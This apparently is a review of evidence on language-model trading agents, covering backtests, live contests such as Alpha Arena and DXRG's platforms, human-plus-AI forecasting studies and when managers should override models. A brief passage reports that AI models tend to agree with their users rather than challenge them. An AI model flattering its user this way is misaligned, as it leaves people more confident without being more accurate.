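A leaderboard with one run per model could also easily put several models in the wrong order. Two runs of the same model in the same period, with different random seeds (numbers that set the random choices in a run), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points.

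### Decisions no better than random

Each run contains up to a few hundred trades, which are better evidence of stock-picking skill than one yearly return. Wang compared each trade with 1,000 alternatives that kept the day and direction but replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector. An agent without skill should land at the 50th percentile on average. The runs averaged the 54th percentile, with seven above the 95th and six below the 5th. Between four and five runs would be expected in each group by chance, so there was no sign of a skilled minority.

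Across 9,101 trades, the agents' choices trailed the S&P 500 fund by 0.10% over the following five days, which is not distinguishable from zero. The stocks they sold beat the fund by 0.32% over the same five days. After 20 days, the stocks they bought were ahead of the fund by 1.01% and the stocks they sold by 0.94%, so choosing which to buy and which to sell added almost nothing.

GPT-5.6 Luna could recall much of what happened in 2022, but its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' real names. With real names, agents mainly held more shares, which raised their market exposure by 0.21 and their return by 1.3 points on average. These results suggest that a model does not necessarily use everything it remembers, though an agent with different instructions might.

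The results apply most directly to general-purpose agents that read public prices and headlines. The models ranged from a very small open one to mid-size commercial ones, and stronger models have appeared since. Each agent answered one prompt per decision and had no tools for further research. Large American companies are also among the hardest to find an advantage in, because so many professionals follow them. KTD-FIN tested more capable models with research tools but gave them no news, so neither benchmark shows what the strongest models could do with a full set of company reports.

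### What the agents did with the news

All five models that traded regularly tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news, and the agents cited news as a reason for 29% of their trades. But the content of the news did not improve their choices. The correlation between the benchmark's news score and the next five days' return, relative to the S&P 500 fund, was 0.004. When Wang reran two of the models without headlines, their returns changed by −0.3 percentage points. Giving each stock another company's headlines changed returns by −2.2 points. Both changes were within the noise.

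The agents were better at following rules than at picking stocks. An instruction to keep at least 30% in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. The instruction did not measurably change the return or improve the choice of stocks. A fund that already has a proven strategy might therefore use such an agent to carry it out.

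The headlines had slight predictive value. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of their tone had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, measured from the next open (t-statistic 2.5). This agrees with Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that language models can extract some information from news before prices fully reflect it. But a portfolio based on the ratings would have replaced 82% of its top-ranked stocks every day, and a cost of just 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have erased the profit.

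## Do language-model agents make money in live markets?

A live test solves the memory problem, because an agent that trades today cannot have read about tomorrow's prices. It is also fair to models whose training data ends at different times. *Time Travel is Cheating* (2025), which introduced DeepFund, an early live benchmark, notes that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and DeepSeek-V3's in July 2024, so a backtest on the months in between would favor DeepSeek-V3.

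The drawback of live testing is that each trading day happens only once. Running many copies of an agent at once doesn't help much, because they all trade in the same market. Small differences in timing can also affect results. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, compared identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 while the second gained $21. In two other pairs, one agent gained $17 while the other lost $38, and one gained $9 while the other lost $75. A contest of a few weeks is too short for such chance differences to even out.

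Live tests also don't always use real money. Many use paper accounts, which record trades at current prices without sending them to the market. A paper account deducts only the trading costs included in its software, and its orders never move prices against it.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the American research lab Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ether. These contracts track an asset's price, have no expiry date, and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money.

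Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Every two to three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, along with the state of its account. The models received no news and no record of their earlier decisions. Each could open a position, hold it or close it, and had to choose the size, the leverage and an exit plan. All six had the same instructions. The season lasted about 17 days and ended on November 3, with these balances according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

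| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Together the accounts lost 29.5% of the $60,000. An account that stayed in cash would have come third.

The results are so extreme because the models borrowed heavily. On October 20, Claude's account was worth about $12,300 and held positions worth about $91,200, or 7.4 times as much. At that leverage, a 1% move in prices changes the account's value by 7.4%. The account was up 23% at that point and down 42% two weeks later.

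Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill for the same reason. If Bitcoin's volatility is 40% a year, an account holding five times its own value in Bitcoin has a 17-day return with a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points, so a gain of 22% is only about half a standard deviation. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, and the accounts that take the most risk tend to finish a short contest at the top or bottom regardless of skill. Qwen also reported the highest confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 saw no link between confidence and results.

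Nof1 did not expect any model to do well. It lists the short period, the small sample and the influence of its own instructions among the season's flaws. In early trials, the agents traded so often for tiny gains that fees dominated their results. In response, Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades and introduced leverage, so part of the risk-taking came from the contest's design. The models were also sensitive to formatting. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the instructions explained the order.

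A second round, Season 1.5, began on November 20, 2025 with $320,000 at stake, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Eight models each traded US technology stocks in four versions of the contest, with $10,000 in each account. Only six of the 32 accounts reportedly had a profit when the round ended on December 3, although the S&P 500 rose over those two weeks.

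The winner was Grok 4.20, which had entered as an unnamed "mystery model". According to Aigazine, its best account ended at $14,673, a gain of 47%. A second Aigazine article gives Grok's return as 12.11%, which is probably an average across its four accounts. Even if none of the models had any skill, the best of the 32 accounts would typically finish about two standard deviations above the average, so a 47% gain in one account is not surprising.

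The models' ranking also changed between rounds. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 came first and second in the cryptocurrency round, but in the stock round each had lost about 40% by the time Aigazine reported their balances, some time after the official end. Nof1 does not appear to have held a third round, since Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an overview from late November, covers only two.

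### Fifty days of stocks and prediction markets

Academic live tests have used more models and taken less risk. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each model managed two simulated portfolios at live prices. One could hold 15 large American stocks and cash. The other could hold bets on ten questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays out if a stated event, such as a recession in 2025, happens. The models saw prices, recent news and their own past portfolios. They could not borrow or sell short, and they paid no trading costs.

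All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3% and a median of 3.6%. The S&P 500 rose by a little over 5% between the same dates, so most of the models would have done better by buying an index fund. Yu and colleagues left this benchmark out of their results table. GPT-4.1 had the highest return and a Sharpe ratio of 2.64, but over 50 days that ratio corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.2, before any adjustment for the rising market.

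On Polymarket, the models had no rising market to benefit from. Only four of the 21 made money, and the median model lost 22%. The best, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gained 21%, and the worst, a reasoning version of Qwen3, lost 58%. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's success with stocks and its success on Polymarket.

The correlation between the models' returns and their scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer, was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. With only 21 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so there is no sign that higher-scoring models trade better and not enough evidence to conclude that they trade worse.

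Yu and colleagues checked whether the agents were guessing at random by calculating what each portfolio would have returned if it had been adopted several days late. Delay reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2 percentage points, so the timing of the agents' decisions had some value there. In stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved returns. Even when prompt decisions do better than delayed ones, they can still lose money. On October 13, for example, most agents bet on a ceasefire in Ukraine after two headlines that seemed relevant, but the market price hardly moved.

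### Agent Market Arena

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Its benchmark, Agent Market Arena, ran four agent designs with five language models each. From August 1 to September 30, 2025, each of the 20 combinations made one decision a day on each of four assets, in simulated portfolios. A combination received the asset's daily return if it chose to buy and the negative of that return if it chose to sell, with no deduction for trading costs.

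Qian and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". One design, HedgeFundAgent, produced exactly the same result whichever model it used, so the table below counts it once, leaving 16 distinct results for each asset.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Results that beat holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 of 16 |
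| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | 12 of 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 of 16 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | 1 of 16 |

Agents beat holding the asset in only 15 of the 64 results. Twelve of those involved BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell over the two months, so an agent could have beaten holding the shares by staying in cash. Much of the optimism comes from the Tesla results, where the best agent had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the stock. That difference is small for a two-month test, and the agent's return was six percentage points lower than the stock's.

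Qian and colleagues also found that changing an agent's design affected its returns more than changing its language model, which is plausible. On each of the four assets, HedgeFundAgent's return was the same to two decimal places with five different models. The researchers attribute this stability to the way the agent combines the outputs of its many sub-agents, but with matches this exact, it seems more likely that the surrounding program determined the trades.

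### The currency test in Hong Kong

In July 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school published *Testing AI in the Real World*, a test of newer models in a different market. Ten agents began trading in April with $100,000 each. They could trade major currency pairs, an S&P index and precious metals. All ten had the same tools, data and leverage settings, and the researchers did not prescribe a strategy.

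After six weeks, returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. Kimi and ByteDance's Seed also made money, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax had substantial losses. The announcement compares the models only with one another and with their starting capital. That standard is reasonable for currencies but less suitable for the S&P index. One currency rises only as another falls, so currency traders have no rising market to match.

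DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades. Qwen, Kimi and Seed, the three most profitable, made between 500 and 800, while Grok made about 200. This resembles KTD-FIN, where the agents that traded most also did worst, though ten accounts over six weeks cannot establish a pattern. The school warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term ability.

Qwen models won both this test and the first season of Alpha Arena, but these wins are weak evidence that Qwen models are good at trading. The name covers many different models. Qwen3-Max lost heavily in Alpha Arena's stock round, and two other Qwen models had the worst and third-worst returns on Polymarket. Also, with enough contests and only a few families of models, one family is likely to win several by chance.

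### Thousands of agents with real money

The largest record comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that built two trading platforms and let users configure the agents. Barton and colleagues at DXRG report that neither platform's agents showed any ability to predict prices. They have little commercial reason to publish this result, and they also describe three of their own earlier findings that they had to retract.

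The first platform, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days, from February 26 to March 18, 2026. Its users funded 3,505 accounts with real Ether. Every account used the same Qwen3 model to trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy as jokes or for speculation. Users could write instructions for their agents and set five sliders that controlled things like risk and trade size. Each agent decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait.

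Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Fees explain much of this. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an account that moved its whole balance into a token and out again 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices never changed. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or 86 per account, though most accounts would not have traded their full balance each time. The platform also periodically eliminated the weakest token. These conditions were harsh for any trader, and there was no comparison group of people trading under them, so we cannot conclude from the 16.2% that the agents did worse than humans would have.

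Users as a group lost a much smaller share of their money than the median account did. They deposited 4,984 Ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. Large accounts must therefore have lost proportionally less, perhaps because some of the money in them was never traded.

The agents often bought or sold at the same time. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a single minute. Of the 908 accounts that bought on launch day, 82 still held the token when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89% of those 82 had a loss. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. Every account used the same model and saw the same market, so their decisions were far from independent.

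Users who gave concrete, numerical instructions were 4.2 times as likely as the typical user to make a profit. Among the 87 who used only the sliders and never wrote to their agent, 41% made a profit. Clear limits may help, but users chose how to steer their agents, and more careful or experienced people may have preferred the sliders.

### Agents against retail traders

DXRG's second platform, DXAP, provides the missing comparison with ordinary traders. Its users created more than 500 agents between June 8 and August 15, 2026, and about 100 were active at any time. The agents traded roughly 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena used. Most had paper accounts of $10,000, a few used real money, and nearly all ran on Qwen3.7-Plus. Barton and colleagues compared them with traders from the exchange's leaderboard whose accounts held between $1,000 and $100,000.

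| Measure, to August 15 | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money, 4 days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade, 4 days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit, one week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of positions betting on a rise | 78% | 60% |

The gap between 41% and 50% may be due to chance. The 41% is based on 353 trades that agents made over four days, and its standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points if those trades were independent. But trades made on the same day are subject to the same market movements, and Barton and colleagues found that treating them as independent makes margins of error about 2.5 times too small. With that correction, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. The difference in the share of profitable accounts is much harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single week in which the agents were betting more heavily on rising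 prices. A leaderboard may also overrepresent good traders.

The agents also lost money over the longer record. By July 26, they had lost a total of $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fees, so fees account for about a third of the losses. They also traded in simulated accounts, where conditions were easier than in a real market. Orders never moved prices, the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to one another were left out, and losing positions could stay open longer than the real exchange would have allowed.

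### Where the money went

Barton and colleagues traced much of the loss to leverage. The agents typically used leverage of 5, which means putting up collateral worth a fifth of the position. A 20% price move against the trader would wipe out the collateral, and the exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position somewhat before that point. A sensible trader uses less leverage for more volatile assets, but the agents used the same amount for everything. The table divides 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the asset had been over the previous day.

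| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The most volatile group of assets was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest group. To keep risk constant, an agent that used leverage of 5 for the calmest group should have used about 0.9 for the most volatile. The exchange liquidated only 3.2% of all positions, but those positions accounted for 74% of gross losses.

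The users' settings explained leverage much better than market conditions did. Agents whose users chose trend-following and the highest trading-frequency setting accounted for about 11% of positions but 62% of liquidations. Asking agents to calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation did not help. Agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size, and the exchange liquidated 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for the others.

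The agents also failed to hold on to gains. About 43% of positions were ahead by at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. This statistic alone exaggerates the problem, because any volatile asset is likely to rise by 3% at some point, and nobody knows in advance which peak will be the last. A better test is whether an exit rule set at the start would have improved results. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position (95% interval 21 to 57). Roughly 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Even so, none of the 16 exit rules they tested would have made the agents profitable.

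The third problem was that the agents' choice of assets depended on what the program displayed. Each agent saw a short list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. Assets on this list made up 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as the trend among the unlisted gainers just below it would predict. Assets on either side of the cutoff were otherwise very similar, so this is strong evidence that the display caused the difference.

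It also led the agents to buy after prices had already moved. On average, an asset had moved 1.4% in the agent's favor over the four hours before the agent entered such a trade, and showed no clear gain over the next four. When the agents chose among assets that had just risen sharply, their picks did slightly worse over the next hour than random picks would have.

A stronger model might not have fixed this. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 situations recorded from the platform. On average, each model's choice fell about 2.6% short of the best available trade, and the models differed by only about one basis point. When they had to choose a trade, their choices ranked no higher than random ones. Running the test cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-Plus. The test measured short-term decisions based on the platform's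 information, so a stronger model with better data or a longer horizon could still do better.

### A portfolio that beat the index without its language models

Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their paper-trading account gained 34.5% in live markets from March 11 to August 28, 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account also beat a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100.

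The system combines a fixed rule with two agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule ranks about 160 stocks by their gains over the past one and three months and buys the top ten, with most of the money in the highest-ranked. One agent reads company news and can slightly change how much of each stock to hold, and the other reads economic news and can influence how much to keep in cash. If an agent's answer is missing or unusable, the program uses a simple formula instead.

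The account ran on these fallbacks for the whole period. No language model contributed to the 34.5%, which came from a momentum strategy that holds a few recent winners. This kind of strategy suited the 2026 market, in which a trend-following rule also beat every agent in rta-bench-1.

The strategy also took a lot of risk. Its maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the index fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. An investor who borrowed to hold 2.5 times as much of the index fund would have earned roughly 33% after interest, with a drawdown of about 16%. By that comparison, the account's higher return was not evidence of alpha.

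To estimate what the language models would have added, Jia and colleagues simulated the same months with the agents switched on and off. All three versions gained between 55.5% and 58.7%. The simulation overstated returns, exceeding the real account's by about 26 percentage points over the dates they shared, but the differences between versions are still informative. The version that let the economic agent set the amount of cash had the highest return. That agent advised keeping 5% in cash on 113 of the 117 days with usable answers. A rule that always kept 5% in cash did about as well without calling a model.

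The news agent had even less effect. It made about 130 calls a day to rate the stocks, but on its own it never changed which ones the system bought or moved any stock's share of the portfolio by more than a tenth of a percentage point. It could do little more, because the momentum rule chose the stocks before the program used the agent's ratings. These simulations therefore cannot show whether the agent read the news well.

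## Do managers who use AI do better than people or machines alone?

Language-model agents trading on their own in live markets have mostly lost money or trailed an index, and few fund companies let them trade this way. More often, a manager uses AI as a research assistant that reads documents or makes forecasts, while a person chooses the trades. AI can also propose trades for a person to approve or reject, or trade within rules a person sets, such as which stocks are allowed and how much cash to hold. AI research helps only if the manager makes good use of it, while a person approving trades has to recognize the bad ones and a person setting rules has to get them right in advance.

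### Adding analysts' forecasts to a model

The best-known test of combining people with machines concerns stock analysts. They work for brokerages and publish target prices, which are usually forecasts of a share's price a year ahead. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an "AI analyst" to compete with them. It combines several machine-learning methods and uses the company filings, industry figures and economic data available just before each human forecast. The paper's January 2022 draft used 948,054 target prices from 11,341 analysts.

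The AI's forecast was more accurate than the analyst's in 54.5% of cases from 2001 to 2018, according to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarized Cao and colleagues' published paper. The share was 53.7% in the paper's first draft, which covered fewer years, and 55.9% in the 2022 draft. The researchers write that they kept improving the model until they were confident it could beat analysts as a whole. If they judged this on the test years, the win rate is partly a result of those repeated adjustments. Their findings about where the AI and the analysts each do better are more informative.

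Analysts did better on small and rarely traded companies, on companies facing financial distress or fast-changing competition, and on those with many intangible assets, such as patents. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information. Most of the AI's lead came from biases in the analysts' forecasts. When the researchers used machine learning to predict and remove those biases, the share of cases in which analysts beat the AI rose from 44.2% to 48.2%, which closed 69% of the gap to 50%.

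Cao and colleagues combined analysts and AI by giving the model the analysts' forecasts as extra inputs. The combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts, compared with 54.5% for the AI alone, according to the researchers' own account in IR Impact, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). In a direct comparison, the combined model beat the AI-only model 54.8% of the time. The analysts' forecasts therefore contained useful information that the AI-only model lacked, though the improvement was modest.

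The combination helped more with extreme errors, defined as those larger than 90% of the errors analysts had made on the same company over the previous three years. It avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. (The figures in the 2022 draft were 76% and 32%.) This matters most to a fund with a few large positions, because one very bad forecast can do it serious harm.

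However, no person reviewed the combined model's answer, and the model set the weight given to the analysts. The results therefore support using people as a source of information, but provide little evidence on whether people should make the final decision.

The study's evidence on AI as a research assistant comes from what happened when new data became available, such as satellite images of retailers' parking lots, which analysts need machine learning to use. Analysts who covered the companies in the new data improved relative to the AI analyst, mainly at brokerages that had hired AI staff. But the AI analyst's listed inputs did not include such images, so some of the improvement may have come from the data alone.

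All these results concern forecasts of share prices. Cao and colleagues did not test earnings forecasts, because executives have some discretion over reported earnings and like to meet analysts' forecasts.

### Hedge funds after ChatGPT

Hedge funds rarely disclose how they use ChatGPT, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from their trades. They had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and answer 14 questions about the next quarter, such as whether the company expected its revenue to change. Each answer became a score from −1 to 1. For every hedge fund company and quarter, the researchers then measured how much the scores helped to explain changes in its holdings:

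reliance = R²(stock facts and ChatGPT scores) − R²(stock facts only)

R² is the share of the variation in a company's trades that a regression explains, and the stock facts are five ordinary ones, such as size and recent return. A company counted as an adopter if the scores raised R² by more than chance plausibly would. By this test, 21% of hedge fund companies had adopted generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. In a survey of 33 of the companies, 21% reported using it by the end of 2022, 33% by 2023 and 63% by 2024.

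The performance results cover 644 companies from 2016 to September 2024. From mid-2022, quarterly alpha at companies at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI rose 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points above its earlier level, relative to companies at the 25th. That is 1.8% to 3.5% a year, which the abstract rounds to 2–4%. Only large, old and active companies gained. Companies that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained several times as much as the rest. Asset managers that did not run hedge funds had no clear gain.

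The abstract describes the 2–4% as the advantage of adopters over non-adopters, but the estimate compares high reliance with low reliance. The high and low percentiles are 0.32 apart on the reliance scale, while surveyed companies that said they used generative AI scored only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than those that said they did not. Most of the variation in reliance must therefore reflect something other than whether a company uses AI, perhaps partly how heavily it does.

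Some of the measured reliance on AI is probably noise. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Goyal (2025) notes that adding predictors never lowers R², even if they are useless. For a company that trades 60 stocks, adding 14 columns of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.24, close to the sample's average reliance of 0.26. Companies with few holdings therefore tend to look like heavy users of AI. The measure also ignores direction, so a fund that sold every stock ChatGPT rated highly would count as relying on it. Goyal still believes the paper's central result.

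The design only partly separates the effect of AI from the quality of the companies that use it. The main regressions subtract the earlier difference between companies with high and low reliance on AI, rather than comparing each company with its own past, and companies can move between those groups every quarter. If better companies moved into the high group after 2022, the results would show a gain even if AI had no effect. A second test, which followed a fixed group of early adopters, gave similar results and is stronger evidence. But those companies may also have been quick to buy AI stocks, which did very well in those years. Chen and colleagues' comparison of sibling funds controls for the adviser more directly, but it covers AI-driven funds, so it does not show how much AI helps human managers.

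Sheng and colleagues also used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment. If AI caused the gains, they should have been smaller in quarters with more outages. They were smaller when measured by raw returns or by alpha relative to the market, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for more factors. About 80% of surveyed funds noticed little or no effect from outages, so the test could not have shown much. An earlier abstract of *Generative AI and Asset Management* relied on the outages to identify AI's effect and put the gain at 3–5%.

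The returns come from the US stock holdings that companies report each quarter, so they leave out fees, short positions and trades within the quarter. Measured this way, the average company's alpha was −1.6% per quarter over the full sample, so a gain of 0.87 points would still leave a typical company with negative alpha.

### What large managers use AI for, and what they measure

Most hedge funds that use generative AI seem to treat it as a research assistant. In a 2025 survey of 45 funds by Sheng and colleagues, 91% of the funds that used the technology used it to process text and data, and 65% used it to improve decisions or strategies, for example by screening stocks or generating ideas. Just over half said it had a moderate or significant influence on their investment decisions. More than 70% of funds found it at least moderately difficult to fit the tools into their existing work.

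Some firms let AI propose strategies. Man Group said in 2025 that its AlphaGPT system generates trading ideas, then codes and backtests them. It also said that its investment committee had approved some of the resulting signals for live trading. The company has not published separate returns for those signals, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are better than those its researchers devise, or whether the committee improves the selection.

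Firms more often report time saved. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude had raised its productivity by about 20%, equivalent to 213,000 hours. At $200 an hour, those hours would be worth about $43 million a year. That is about 0.2 basis points of the fund's nearly $2 trillion, so AI would have to improve investment decisions to noticeably affect returns.

The largest firms' enthusiasm for AI is also weak evidence that it adds alpha. *BlackRock, Vanguard, Fidelity lead inaugural AI index for asset managers* (Randall, 2026) reports a widening gap between AI leaders and laggards among 30 of the world's largest investment firms. The top two, BlackRock and Vanguard, mostly manage index funds, which don't try to beat the market. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes the argument that agents can help human managers by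 analyzing investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale. This is plausible, but an agent that analyzes 1,000 companies adds alpha only if the manager makes better trades as a result.

### When a person should overrule the model

The usual argument for human oversight is that people notice things a model misses. They often do, but that can justify taking a person's view into account without justifying an override. Suppose a model's forecasts have a typical error of σₘ, a manager's have a typical error of σₕ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. If neither is biased, the most accurate average gives the manager a weight of

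w = (σₘ² − ρσₘσₕ) / (σₘ² + σₕ² − 2ρσₘσₕ)

When the model's typical error is 30 points, the manager's is 36, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best average gives the manager's forecast a weight of 0.32. That average has a typical error of 28 points, lower than either forecast alone. If the manager's forecast replaces the model's instead, the error rises to 36 points. Once the correlation reaches 0.83, including the manager's forecast no longer helps, because its errors are mostly the same as the model's.

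Kanokogi (2026), in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, argues that AI does well on investment exams but still tends to agree with its user, while good analysts are skeptical. A manager who asks such a model to check an idea may get back the same opinion with better arguments, which may make the manager more confident without making them more accurate.

An override makes sense when the manager can identify specific cases where the model is likely to be wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s: a formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the movies this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In investing, a model might buy a stock because it looks cheap on last quarter's accounts, even though the company has just admitted that those accounts were false. Cao and colleagues' results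 suggest that such cases are most common among distressed companies and those with hard-to-value assets.

Funds rarely publish the trades that a model proposed and a manager rejected, so the best records of overrides come from other fields. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because staff had a specific reason for them, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic. A fund manager may make the same error with a favorite stock.

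Experiments with AI have had similar results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 of them in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Few of these experiments involved investing, but they suggest that adding a human approver to a good model can easily make its decisions worse.

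Sheng and colleagues come closest to testing this question in hedge funds. They sorted trades by whether they agreed with AI signals, and found average returns of 2.57% per quarter for trades that agreed and 0.35% for those that did not. The medians were 0.35% and 0.04%, so a few very large results produced most of the gap. The researchers also did not know whether managers saw any AI signals. They estimated the signals from each hedge fund company's own trades in the same quarter, so if a company tended to sell stocks that ChatGPT rated highly, the "AI signal" for those stocks was to sell. The gap therefore does not show that overruling an AI loses money.

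Cao and colleagues' 2022 draft has clearer evidence on disagreements between people and AI, though the people were analysts who never saw the AI's forecasts. A portfolio that bought stocks when the AI was more optimistic than the median analyst, and shorted them when it was less optimistic, had an alpha of 0.75% to 1.14% a month. Siding with the AI was profitable on average, though the cost of trading monthly would reduce the gain.

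Managers are also likely to intervene at bad times. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Even a good strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, will earn less than cash in nearly one year in three, and a manager who switches it off after each bad year may miss the recovery. Managers have good reason to override a model when there is evidence that its data are wrong or that its market has changed, but not just because it has lost money.

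A fund can test whether its overrides help by comparing what the rejected trades would have earned with what the fund earned on the money instead. Suppose a manager rejects 100 independent trades a year, and their returns relative to the alternatives have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average has a standard error of 1 point, so the rejected trades would have to fall short of the alternatives by 2 points on average to reach a t-statistic of 2. A manager who rejects only five trades a year would need 20 years to collect as much evidence.

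Setting rules in advance avoids some of these problems, because the manager decides before becoming attached to a position or alarmed by a loss. It also suits language-model agents, which follow cash limits more reliably than they pick stocks. But no set of rules covers every event. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* imagines a hedge fund with one agent that drafts trade ideas, another that monitors risk and a third that reconciles positions, each reporting to a person. It advises investors to ask who watches the agents and whether the kill switch works. A person who can stop all trading when a data feed fails may be useful even if their opinions about individual stocks add nothing.

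## When do groups of human investors beat individuals?

People who pool their opinions gain accuracy only if they make different mistakes. The same is true of a manager who averages their own forecast with a model's. Pooling usually makes returns steadier, but the evidence that it raises them is much weaker.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose several people forecast a share's price. Their forecasts are right on average, each has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of n such forecasts has an error variance (the square of its typical error) of

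σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The term (1 − ρ)/n comes from mistakes that each person makes alone, and it shrinks as the group grows. Adding members does not reduce the ρ before it, which comes from mistakes that people share.

If each person's typical error is 10 points, the average of five forecasts has an error of about 8.2 points when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, and about 5.3 when ρ is 0.1. Adding more people hardly helps when ρ is high. At 0.6, the average of even an unlimited number of forecasts would have an error of 7.7 points, which is more than the 7.4 for two forecasts with a ρ of 0.1. Analysts who read the same filings and talk to the same executives probably make highly correlated errors. The formula also leaves out bias. If everyone is 5 points too optimistic, the average is too.

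Investment strategies combine in the same way. If n strategies are equally volatile, each has a Sharpe ratio of S, and the returns of any two have a correlation of ρ, a fund that divides its money equally among them has

combined Sharpe ratio = S√(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Ten strategies that each have a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 have a combined ratio of about 1.58 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.67 if the correlation between each pair is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more such strategies would never raise the combined ratio above 0.71.

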